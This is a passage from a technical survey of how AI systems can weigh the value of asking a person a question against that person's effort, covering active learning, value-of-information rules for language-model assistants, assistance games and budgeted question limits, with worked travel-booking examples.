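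The researchers tested the rule on two weeks of recorded activity from a program manager and a developer. For the program manager, it asked 6 questions, reached 67.9% accuracy and had a net gain of 100. Asking whenever the model was unsure took 88 questions and reached almost the same accuracy, 66.7%, but had a net loss of 371. Asking at random half the time took 169 questions and had a net loss of 812. For the developer, the rule asked 3 questions and had a net gain of 66, while the alternatives had net losses of 79 and 200.

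The losses mostly reflect the cost of asking too many questions, which neither alternative tried to avoid. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of questions is fairer to random choice, which reached 59.3% accuracy for the program manager and 50% for the developer, while the rule reached 67.9% and 92.3%. Two people are too few to show how large the advantage would be for others.

### Stopping too early

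Every version of the rule so far values one label at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that such a rule may stop when a set of labels would still reduce the total cost. In the travel example, one reply that was right only 65% of the time was worth nothing. If the assistant asks twice, with independent errors, and the traveller answers "direct" both times, the probability that they want a direct flight rises from 30% to about 60%, and the assistant books that flight instead. Averaged over all the possible replies, the two questions together are worth about 0.04. If each question costs 0.01, asking both is worthwhile, but a one-step rule gives the first question a net value of −0.01, so the assistant asks neither.

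*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2007) gives a stopping test that avoids this mistake. The learner should stop only if, for every number k, the expected error now is no greater than the expected error after k more labels plus the cost of those k labels. The comparison leaves out the cost of labels already bought.

The test needs a forecast of how fast the error will fall. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn get one by fitting several standard learning curves to the classifier's mistakes on randomly chosen examples. Those examples need labels too, and they usually improve the model less than the ones active learning would pick. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps, and the algorithm the researchers tested looks only one step ahead.

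The one-step rule stops at the right time when labels have diminishing returns. A set of labels is then worth at most the sum of what each label is worth alone, so if no single label covers its cost, no set does. The risk of stopping too early is greatest when one label is too weak to change a decision but several together could, as with the traveller's unreliable replies.

Many active learning projects use stopping rules that don't include a price. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 of these on nine data sets. Four stopped while accuracy was still rising rapidly. Others often failed to stop, and one, which waits for the model's greatest uncertainty to fall below a threshold, stopped in only 11% of runs. The researchers used their cost formula to find the best of the 13 rules for each case. For mammograms, two of the three best rules were among those that stop late, and for advertising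 the best rule stopped at about the point where accuracy levelled off. The price therefore affected the choice of rule, but not when that rule stopped during a project.

### Interrupting annotators to save time

A learner can also save effort by asking for an answer before the person has finished reading. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013) let the learner choose both the document and how many of its opening words the annotator sees. It picks the combination with the highest value of

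(expected reduction in error) − λ × (number of words shown),

where λ is the price per word. At a price of 0.0001, showing 100 words is worthwhile only if the label should cut the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Showing annotators fewer words gives more labels for the same reading time, but more of those labels are wrong. On a collection of film reviews, simulated annotators who saw ten words were right about 70% of the time, over 15 percentage points less than those who saw the whole review. A model trained on the ten-word labels reached 65% accuracy after the annotators had read 5,000 words, while a model trained on whole-review labels needed about 25,000. The first model had about 500 unreliable labels, and the second had a little over 100 more reliable ones. On online posts about aviation and cars, showing ten words did worse than showing whole posts, and showing 50 words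 did best.

The annotators in these experiments were classifiers trained on separate data. The researchers also chose naive Bayes, which had performed better with wrong labels than the two other learning methods they tried. A model more sensitive to wrong labels would probably need its annotators to read more.

The penalty per word, λ, also serves a different purpose here than in *Selective Supervision*. Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues set λ to a constant, γ, times the model's current error, so it halves when the error does. They reason that improvements get harder to find as the model gets better, so it is worth spending more annotator time on them. But a minute of reading is just as tiring for the annotator after the model improves, so λ can't represent the effort of reading. Instead, it paces the use of a fixed budget. A high γ favoured short extracts and did better early on, while a low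 γ allowed longer ones and did better later or caught up.

In a follow-up, *Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2014) timed real annotators, five on the film reviews and three on the online posts, who could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. The table gives the results for film reviews, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Words shown | Seconds per review | "I don't know" | Seconds per label obtained |
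|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 53% | 12.1 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 33% | 12.2 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 24% | 14.3 |
| 75 | 15.9 | 12% | 18.1 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 13% | 19.2 |

Ten times as many words took only about three times as long, so the earlier assumption that effort is proportional to word count overstated the savings from very short extracts. Interrupting still helped. In a simulation with these timings, an hour of labelling gave the model a score of 0.792 with 25 words per review and 0.752 with 100. The score measures how well the model ranks positive reviews above negative ones, with 1 being perfect. For the online posts, the best length was 50 words.

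In the follow-up, the learner multiplies a document's usefulness by the chance of getting an answer and divides by the seconds needed, instead of subtracting the cost. This matched or beat the best fixed length, and nobody had to find that length first. Without the usefulness score, the learner found that annotators readily labelled posts with certain terms in the subject line, kept choosing those posts, and soon stopped improving.

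### Where the exchange rate comes from

Many projects don't know the exchange rate that subtraction requires. Kapoor and colleagues don't see this as a serious constraint, because "appropriate real-world conversions" can put different costs on one scale. But they don't explain how to find the conversions, and their own figures of one cent and $10 are assumptions. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues give a better reply, a formula that uses quantities a project can often look up or estimate, such as a salary or the number of predictions. These quantities replace the single constant that Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn had used for the cost of a label relative to an error.

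A rough estimate of the labelling cost is often enough. For questions A and B, a project only has to know whether a second is worth more or less than 0.31. If the mammogram label cost ten times as much, one percentage point of accuracy would still be worth over 260,000 labels. In the advertising case, the same increase would mean one point was worth 40 labels instead of 400, so the cost needs a more careful estimate there.

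A company that stops labelling while the pool still holds a contract worth 0.005 per second has valued the annotator's time at that rate or higher, even if it never named a rate. Stating the rate lets other people check it.

Even researchers who know the subtraction method well divide value by cost when they have a budget but no rate for converting between the two. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Kapoor and Horvitz consider whether to spend a medical budget on more tests for the current patient or on filling gaps in past patients' records. They rank the options by information gained per unit of cost, and add that subtraction still works when value and cost can be measured in a single currency.

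The conversion is hardest to defend when the person answering is an unpaid user. A radiologist's salary gives some idea of what four minutes cost, but the program manager who answered BusyBody's pop-ups charged nothing for it, and the researchers themselves chose the costs of 8 and 1 for interrupting the manager.

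## Communication costs in assistance games

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share one reward that includes both the benefit of a better result and the person's effort. Someone still has to choose how to weigh effort against benefit, but that weighting becomes part of the description of what the person wants.

### A shared reward that subtracts effort

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make the shared reward depend on a goal, θ, which the human knows and the assistant doesn't. Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing the next act, and the two policies together give an expected return of

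J = expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) R(s, h, a; θ), summed over the time steps t,

where s is the state of the environment, h and a are the acts of the human and the assistant, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt this definition to conversation. Their state includes everything the two players have said so far, and a message counts as an act. They split the shared reward into two parts:

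R = G(s, θ) − C(user's act, assistant's act).

The goal reward, G, measures how well the final result suits the user's wish, and the players receive it only when the conversation ends. The players incur the communication cost, C, during the conversation. It covers the effort of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving a wrong action. If the travel assistant asks one question with a communication cost of 0.1 and then books the right ticket, the traveller and the assistant both score 0.9.

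The communication cost C applies to corrections as well as questions. The rule in *Selective Supervision* charged only for labels, and the recipient of the voice messages never wrote back to dispute a prediction. In a conversation, the user can reply "no, I wanted a direct flight" without being asked. Like an answer to a question, that reply gives the assistant information and takes effort to write.

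Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate single responses and the system learns to produce highly rated ones. They argue that the usual method discourages clarifying questions because it gives the system no incentive to stay uncertain about the user's goal. In an assistance game, the benefit of a question later in the conversation can outweigh the effort it takes.

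### Replacing the person with a model

A game with two players is hard to solve because each player's best action depends on what the other will do. The usual approach is to fix a model of the person that gives the probability of each thing they might say, given their wish and the conversation so far. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game becomes a planning problem for one player. Because the assistant can't see the wish, this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden.

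The assistant plans with a belief, a probability for each possible wish, and uses the model of the person to update it:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × (probability that a person with wish θ would say this).

Suppose the travel assistant assigns a 30% probability to the traveller wanting a direct flight and assumes that replies are right 90% of the time. If the traveller answers "direct", multiplying each prior probability by the probability of that answer gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a direct flight and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the cheapest ticket. The probability that the traveller wants a direct flight therefore rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

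The best plan for this problem gives the best help to the modelled person, who may differ from the real one. If the traveller's replies are right only 65% of the time but the assistant assumes 90%, it will follow every reply and book the right ticket 65% of the time. Booking the cheapest ticket without asking would be right 70% of the time. Asking therefore lowers the expected result by 0.05, even before the assistant subtracts the penalty for asking. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that an assistant with a poor model of how people communicate could perform badly with real people.

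### Earlier models with a price on information

Researchers were penalising questions in this way before they used the term "assistance games". Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers a system that has to make one decision for a user and can first ask about the user's preferences. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which gives each outcome a value from 0 for the least favourite to 1 for the favourite. A typical question compares an outcome with a gamble. For example, the system might ask a traveller whether they would prefer a flight with one stop to a 60% chance of their favourite flight and a 40% chance of their least favourite. A traveller who says yes values the one-stop flight at 0.6 or more, unless they answered by mistake, which the model allows for.

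Each question q has a cost c(q), which stands for the mental burden on the user, the time the question takes and the computation it needs. The value of asking it is

−c(q) + γ Σ p(r) V(belief after r), summed over the possible replies r,

where V is the value of the best choice from then on, whether that is a decision or another question. The discount factor adds a second charge. With γ at 0.95, a question that delays a result worth 1 costs 0.05 even if c(q) is zero.

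V includes the value of later questions, which a one-step rule ignores. In the earlier example of the traveller whose replies are right 65% of the time, no single question could change the booking, but two together were worth about 0.04. Under a plan of at most two questions, the assistant asks the first, and asks the second only if the first reply is "direct", which happens 44% of the time. At 0.01 per question, this plan has an expected cost of 0.0144 and a net value of about 0.027. Under the one-step rule the assistant never asks, and always asking twice has a cost of 0.02. Planning ahead therefore changes both whether the assistant starts asking and when it stops.

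Planning ahead also takes far more computation. In Boutilier's model, every yes-or-no reply splits each piece of the belief in two, so ten replies turn one piece into 1,024 unless the system simplifies the belief along the way. He proposes computing the value of questions in advance and storing an approximation, so the system can respond quickly to users.

An assistant can also learn without asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to Fern and colleagues (2014), who called them hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the hidden-goal version, the assistant infers the goal by watching the person work towards it. Nobody has to set a penalty for questions, and the effort that matters is the work left for the person to do.

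In the *AssistanceZero* experiments, an assistant helped build a house in the block-building computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each correct block that either player placed or removed earned 1, and each wrong one lost 1. A simulated human working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 block actions. With the trained assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human needed 158 actions. Although the reward had no term for human effort, the human did less work because the assistant took over part of the building. Correcting the assistant also took little effort. When a player removed one block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the others itself.

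This works when the person's own work reveals the goal. In other tasks only a person can judge whether a result was good, and Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on that judgement. Their learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it sees the reward for a choice only if it pays a fixed cost c. It tries to minimise its regret,

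expected value of Σ (μ* − R + cQ), summed over the rounds,

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R is the reward the learner gets, and Q is 1 if it pays to see the reward and 0 otherwise.

When each question carries a charge, the best policy asks to see rewards for a number of rounds and then never asks again. This is because a learner that skips a question has the same information in the next round and less time left to use an answer. Suppose a program writes a daily news summary for the next 200 days, and a rating from the reader would improve each later summary by 0.002. The rating is worth about 0.4 now, so if the charge is 0.3, the program should ask. With fewer than 150 days left, it should not. The argument assumes that the reader's taste doesn't change.

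Charging for observations also makes the problem harder. A learner needs many observations to tell two nearly equal options apart. If observing is free, each trial of the slightly worse option loses only the small difference between the two, but here each trial also incurs a charge of c. Worst-case regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see. For 10,000 rounds, these are about 464 and 100, leaving out constant factors.

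A one-step rule stops too early here as well, so Krueger and colleagues estimate how many questions it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best, and multiply that number by c. Their learner asks only if this product is below a multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. The method never quite beat the others they tested, but it was more reliable when they changed c.

Some questions are not worth asking, however little effort they take to answer. The opening position in chess occurs in every game, so a learner gains nothing by asking how good it is. In one test environment, a corridor forks near the end, and only the two final states are worth asking about. A learner that requests the same number of observations in every state wastes most of them. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to planning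 in which the learner's belief is part of the state, which is how Boutilier treats preferences.

The fixed cost leaves out the effort of being on call, which Krueger and colleagues mention. Their learner sees each reward immediately, so the person who provides it has to stay available even when the learner asks nothing. They suggest a cost that depends on the situation and that the person might set.

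### A fixed price and a language model's estimates

Boutilier's user has a utility function that the system can describe with numbers. A request typed in ordinary language could mean many things, and nobody has a ready-made probability for each. Dong and colleagues use a large language model, a program that generates text, to supply the probabilities. The formula is the one-step rule from the travel example, and the language model fills in its terms as follows:

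1. The language model gives a probability to each possible wish.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as five yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how a person with each possible wish would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the chance of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, it adds the question and answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities of the wishes again. The program works out the value of the best act under each new estimate and averages the results.
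5. The program subtracts the value of acting now and the price c to get the net value, and the assistant asks or acts accordingly.

The fourth step is the weakest. Under Bayes' rule, the updated beliefs average out to the original beliefs across the possible replies, so a question that doesn't help tell what the user wants has no value. A language model that estimates the probabilities afresh after each reply may break this rule. If, whatever the reply, it became 90% sure that the user wanted the cheapest ticket, it would give a question about the weather a value of 0.2. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well when guessing animals but less well when diagnosing diseases.

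They tested the method on a guessing game in which the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases; on predicting which of three flights a user would choose; and on online shopping with details removed from the request. They compared the method with assistants that never ask, that ask a fixed number of questions, that decide for themselves when to stop, or that ask until their stated confidence passes a threshold. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 in the guessing game with a penalty of 0.01 per question.

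| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ask 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 12.70 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 11.49 |
| Ask up to 20 questions | 87% | 78% | 20 | 14.40 |
| Value of information | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 14.14 |

The score is the sum of ten animal games worth 1 each and one diagnosis worth 10. The value-of-information method earns 7.6 on the games and 7.8 on the diagnosis, for a total of 15.4, and the communication cost of its roughly 126 questions is 1.26.

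Dong and colleagues emphasise their method's lead over the confidence threshold, but asking up to 20 questions scored slightly higher. In the shopping task with a communication cost of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and their method scored 0.52. They therefore seem to count narrow losses as matches when they report that the method matches or beats the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. There is still good evidence that the method gets close to the best alternative without tuning. The best fixed number of questions depends on the task, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error. In the flight task, the method asked an average of 1.5 questions and did as well as an assistant that always asked four.

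Two games with a communication cost of 0.05 show how the stakes affect when the value-of-information method stops asking questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. An assistant that needed 90% confidence would have continued to question 17 before making the same guess. In the medical game, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method continued to question 13 and changed its answer. The researchers picked these games to illustrate the point, so the games don't show how often the two methods differ this way.

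Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but someone has to choose c, the cost of a question, and the reward for success. If a right guess earns 1 and c is 0.01, the person would answer up to 100 questions to get one animal right. If a correct diagnosis earns 10, they would answer up to 1,000. People can dispute a cost stated this way more easily than a confidence threshold of 90%, which is an advantage. The researchers describe the constant cost as a first approximation and leave improving it to later user studies.

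### Comparing the value of asking with the value of acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) for users who express their wishes in free text. Because the possible wishes are endless, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means. The model then scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

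The assistant drafts a response, and the language model rates it from 0 to 1 against each of the five guesses. The value of acting is the weighted average of these ratings minus the cost of reading the response. The language model also writes five questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's reply, updates the guesses and values the response that the assistant would then give. The value of asking a question is the average of these values over the simulated replies, minus the costs of reading the question and writing the reply. REVOIR asks the best question if asking it is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts.

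In the first test, the price depends on the length of the messages. The user has a budget B for the words they are willing to read in one message and another for the words they are willing to write. The cost of a message with w words is

0 if w is at most B, and (w − B)/B if w is greater.

With budgets of 100 words for reading and 50 for writing, the communication cost is 0 for a 30-word question with a 10-word reply, 0.5 for a 150-word question, and 1 for a 200-word question, which equals the value of a perfect result. The budgets apply to each message separately, so asking twenty short questions adds no cost. Only long messages or simulations that predict no improvement can stop the assistant from asking.

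The test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a correct answer for each possible meaning. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and graded the answers from 0 to 1. The scores fall in a narrow range. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.49, and an assistant that saw the correct answer and only reworded it scored 0.62.

At budgets of 100 and 50 words, REVOIR scored 0.537 for correctness with 1.9 questions per conversation. An otherwise identical assistant that asked questions to reduce uncertainty scored 0.526 with 2.0, and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold scored 0.522 with 3.9. With larger budgets, REVOIR reached 0.553 after 5.6 questions, while the uncertainty-reducing version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. An assistant that took 20 samples of the language model's decision and followed the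 majority scored highest, at 0.564, but used much more computation. The differences in correctness are small. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods based on uncertainty came close to REVOIR's correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The results on the second test, ADAPT, are stronger. The assistant has to prepare meals in a text-based simulation of a household, where the user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the final state satisfies. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% with users it had not seen and 59% with familiar ones. ReflectionDPO, a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that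 always asks, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

The communication cost can't explain much of this reduction in questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005 per question because the methods they were comparing against didn't take costs into account. If a user has ten preferences, satisfying one more is worth 0.1, the cost of 200 questions. REVOIR asked few questions because it predicted that more answers wouldn't improve the meal. When it had examples, it beat the assistant that always asks by 6 points, which suggests that it also made better use of the answers. The figures for the other methods come from the original ADAPT paper. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

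A language model or a program played the user in all these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is reasonable support for the simulated replies, but it doesn't measure effort, since a simulated user doesn't get tired or annoyed. The researchers also chose the budgets of 100 and 50 words, although the method lets users set their own. REVOIR, like the method of Dong and colleagues, looks only one step ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this and name better planning and tests with real users as next steps.

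### When a correction is cheaper than a question

In the travel example so far, a wrong booking was final. Suppose instead that the traveller can send a correction, that the assistant can change the booking free of charge, and that writing the correction takes as much effort as answering a question, 0.1. If the assistant asks first, the traveller always makes that effort, and the result is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it books the cheapest ticket first, the traveller only has to write a correction the 30% of the time that the booking is wrong. The expected result is 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97, which is better than asking first.

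Acting first is better than asking when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a correction, is less than the cost of asking. Here the chance of being wrong is 0.3 and asking costs 0.1, so acting first is better if a correction costs less than 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If a cancellation fee raises the cost of a correction to 0.5, acting first gives 0.85 and asking gives 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is choosing among five equally likely tickets, it is wrong 80% of the time, and asking is better if a correction costs more than 0.125.

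The traveller also has to notice the mistake. If they notice only half of the wrong bookings, acting first gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.835, which is worse than asking. Acting first is better only if they notice at least about three-quarters of them.

REVOIR makes this comparison by adding the value of a possible correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its most likely guess, which is 0.3 in the travel example. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct answers, REVOIR was the only method tested on Llama-3.1-8B whose total number of questions and corrections fell. At its best it scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections, while the uncertainty-reducing version scored 0.58 with 6.9. But the simulated user checks each answer against the true meaning, so it probably notices more mistakes than a busy person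 would.

Correcting a wrong assumption also becomes harder as the assistant does more work based on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this happens. The researchers ran language-model agents more than 6,000 times on 84 tasks with incomplete instructions from an existing benchmark, supplying the missing information at different points. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as with full instructions. Learning it 30% of the way through gave 50%, and by 70% of the way the information no longer helped. Missing input data was less urgent, and supplying it helped a little until about halfway.

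Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the share of the work that already depends on the missing information and can't be recovered. In an assistance game, the cost of a correction therefore has to include the work it undoes. That work is one booking in the travel example, but may be thirty steps of building the wrong table in a hundred-step project. The researchers inserted the information without waiting for the agents to ask, so the experiment measures the value of an answer at each point but not the effort of giving it.

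### Costs built into training

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues calculate the value of each question during the conversation, which takes many calls to a language model. A developer could instead train a policy on simulated conversations, with a reward that subtracts a penalty for each question. That policy would also be an approximate solution to an assistance game with a fixed model of the person. The main drawback is that changing the penalty would require more training, unless the policy took the penalty as an input.

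Many trained policies ignore the effort that questions require from the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to ask questions when another model's use of a tool goes wrong. The reward for a question is the increase, after the reply, in the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal. Staying silent earns zero, so any question that helps even slightly earns more than silence, however much effort it takes the user. In customer-service tasks, the trained model still asked fewer questions than the untrained one, 1.3 per task instead of 4.2, and the average success rate rose from 15.4% with no questions to 17.8%. This shows that training can remove useless questions even when the reward ignores the user's effort.

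PRISM, an assistant that offers help without being asked, does include a cost for bothering the user. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, train a model to estimate the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. The assistant speaks if

p(accept) ≥ F / (F + p(need) × M),

where F is the cost of an unwanted offer and M is the cost of failing to help. At this threshold, the expected cost of speaking equals the expected cost of staying silent. If F and M are equal and the user certainly needs help, the assistant speaks when acceptance is at least 50% likely. If the need is only 10% likely, the threshold rises to 91%.

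PRISM is one of the methods that weight errors unequally, as a bank does when it chooses between approving a fraud and refusing a good customer. One of PRISM's errors is an unwanted offer, which happens to take the user effort. The assistant doesn't ask about the user's goal, and the formula assigns no value to what it might learn from the user's reaction, so the method doesn't weigh the value of information against that effort. The training objective applies the same penalty to unwanted offers.

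On a test set of 233 recorded activity sequences, about 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier model trained for the same task. Like the rule for questions, the threshold depends on good probability estimates. In a test where the estimates of need were poorly calibrated, the formula's threshold gave an F-score of 70, while a fixed threshold of 50% gave 81.

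## Limits on questions and the price of shared attention

A traveller would struggle to say what a second of attention is worth relative to a well-chosen flight, but could easily tell an assistant to ask no more than three questions. A limit also fits the way many people answer questions at work. If a manager sets aside an hour a day for them, one more question takes the place of another, and the benefit of that other answer is lost.

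Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2019), in *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem*, argue for stating limits directly. They study systems that use money or time to gather information piece by piece before classifying a case. An earlier method asked the user for a weight λ that converts resource use into classification errors. They call this weight "unintuitive", because the user can only try different values and see how much the trained system uses. They let the user set a budget instead. A doctor might have an average budget for tests, so that complicated cases can get more tests than simple ones. A service that scans files for malware might have a hard budget, a number of seconds it may never exceed. They argue from examples like these and don't test whether users find budgets easier to set, but the argument is plausible.

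### Caps and confidence thresholds

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of questions. The user can check that the assistant keeps to it, and nobody has to measure effort. But a cap doesn't help the assistant choose which questions to ask, and an assistant that treats a cap of three as a quota will ask all three even when the first answer is enough. A cap works better as a backstop, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, which weighs every question against a price and also stops after a maximum number of rounds.

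If an assistant asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, the user can't tell in advance how many questions to expect, and the assistant may ask even when an answer wouldn't help. For example, a medical assistant may be unsure of a diagnosis that no question to the patient could settle.

Asking only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold avoids this problem, and the best policy under a cap on questions takes this form. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) study a classifier that can request an expert's input, such as a physician's notes on a patient's history, in at most a share β of cases. They prove that the best policy asks when the input would reduce the expected error by more than a threshold. The threshold is the smallest non-negative number that keeps the share of cases above it within β.

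Suppose an expert can help with two cases in ten, and the expert's input would reduce the chance of error by 30 percentage points in one case, 25 in another, 12 in a third and less in the rest. The system should ask about the cases worth 30 and 25. The threshold for asking is 12 points, the benefit of the best question that the cap excludes. If only one of the ten cases would benefit at all, the threshold falls to zero, because the cap no longer excludes anything useful. This calculation requires the expected error with and without the expert's input, which a real system has to learn from data.

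### The price hidden in a time limit

When questions take different amounts of time, the hidden price is a price per second. Let question i have benefit vᵢ and take tᵢ seconds, and let xᵢ be 1 if the system asks it and 0 if not. The person gives T seconds in total, so the system should maximise

Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ T.

Now replace the limit with a charge of λ for every second above T and a refund of λ for every second below it. The system then maximises

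Σ vᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ tᵢxᵢ − T) = Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − λtᵢ) + λT.

The term λT is the same whatever the system asks, and each question has its own bracket. The system should therefore ask question i only if vᵢ is greater than λtᵢ. When λ is zero, it asks every useful question. As λ rises, it first drops the questions with the lowest benefit per second. The shadow price is the lowest λ at which the remaining questions fit into T.

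If the selected questions take exactly T seconds in total, no other set within the limit has a higher benefit before charges. Any other set within the limit takes no more time, so its charges are no higher. Its benefit after charges is no higher either, because the questions were selected to maximize that.

For example, an assistant planning a trip might have four questions for the traveller:

| Question | Benefit | Seconds | Benefit per second |
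|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Budget | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Hotel area | 12 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Activities | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |

The shadow price rises as the traveller gives less time:

| Time limit T | Questions asked | Total benefit | Shadow price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | all four | 40 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | dates, budget, hotel area | 32 | 0.2 |
| 30 seconds | dates, budget | 20 | 0.4 |
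| 10 seconds | dates | 8 | 0.6 |

The traveller can use the price to check the limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, the next question would bring 0.4 per second. If the traveller would gladly answer it for that, the limit is too low.

With a limit of 50 seconds per trip and a price of 0.4, the assistant asks about dates and budget, which brings a benefit of 20 and leaves 20 seconds unused. Asking about budget and hotel area would fill the time and bring 24, but no price can produce that choice because the question about dates has the highest benefit per second. If 50 seconds is only an average, the assistant can ask about dates and budget on every trip and about hotel area on two trips out of three, for an average benefit of 28. Janisch and colleagues note that the best rule for an average limit may need this kind of random choice, while their own method produces fixed rules and can oscillate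 around the target. For a hard limit, they drop the price and remove any option that would exceed the time left.

Under a fixed limit, the shadow price of attention changes from day to day. If the traveller gives 60 seconds and the only open question is worth 1 and takes 50 seconds, the shadow price is zero and the assistant asks the question. On the day with four better questions, the same question would be charged 10. Asking it on the quiet day makes sense if the 60 seconds have no other use, as in a paid annotator's hour, but a traveller who would otherwise be working loses by answering. To fix this, the assistant can also charge for the effort itself, at c per second, and ask only if vᵢ is greater than (c + λ)tᵢ. The limit then sets λ, but someone still has to choose c.

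### Finding the price

A program can adjust λ until spending matches the budget, so a developer doesn't have to guess it. Janisch and colleagues start λ at zero during training, raise it whenever average spending exceeds the budget, and lower it when spending falls below it.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, do something similar for a language-model agent that may call for help at any step of a household task. They first record how tasks unfold with and without help. A fast calculation on these records then gives the best policy for a price r per request and the number of requests it should make, so the researchers can try many prices without retraining the agent. At each step the agent should ask only if

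extra chance of success > r × extra requests,

where the extra requests include the later ones that asking now would cause or avoid. The help came from a stronger model or a search procedure, so the experiment tests the pricing and not the burden on a person.

On the harder of two kinds of task, the agent succeeded 30% of the time without help and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 requests. At a high price, it made 0.4 requests per task and succeeded 47.5% of the time. At a middle price, it made 1.0 requests and succeeded 62.5% of the time, and at a low price, it made 2.2 and succeeded 60% of the time. The last two success rates differ by one task out of 40. The forecast number of requests was accurate at the high price but only half the actual number at the low price, so a team with a strict limit on requests would have to check how many the agent makes.

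Min and colleagues also tried a threshold rule that called for help whenever a step looked difficult enough. On the same tasks, this rule succeeded 42.5% of the time, less often than calling for help at random. Each call made the situation easier, so the weaker agent took over again, got into difficulty, and triggered another call.

### One operator and many robots

Research on robots dealt with limited human attention well before language-model agents. In *Robot, Asker of Questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), a robot asks its operator for help with perception and reasoning, and a user study found that human assistance is a limited resource that needs careful management. In *A Human-Robot Collaborative Traveling Salesman Problem*, Cai and Mostofi (2016) plan for a robot that inspects sites and has both a limited number of questions it can ask an operator and limited energy for moving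 closer to look.

Each limit can have its own price. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies this to assistants that offer help unasked. The assistant takes the value of an offer, subtracts the price of everything the offer would use up, and speaks only if the result exceeds the value of staying silent. Staying silent has value because the assistant can still speak later.

When several robots share operators, a charge for help can also determine which robots get it. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider delivery robots that sometimes get stuck until an operator helps. Computing the best plan for the whole fleet is impractical because each added robot multiplies the number of possible situations. The researchers instead consider each robot separately, with a charge λ for every step of help. A robot's Whittle index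 is the lowest charge at which helping it is no better than leaving it alone. Three operators would help the three robots with the highest indices, skipping any whose index is not positive.

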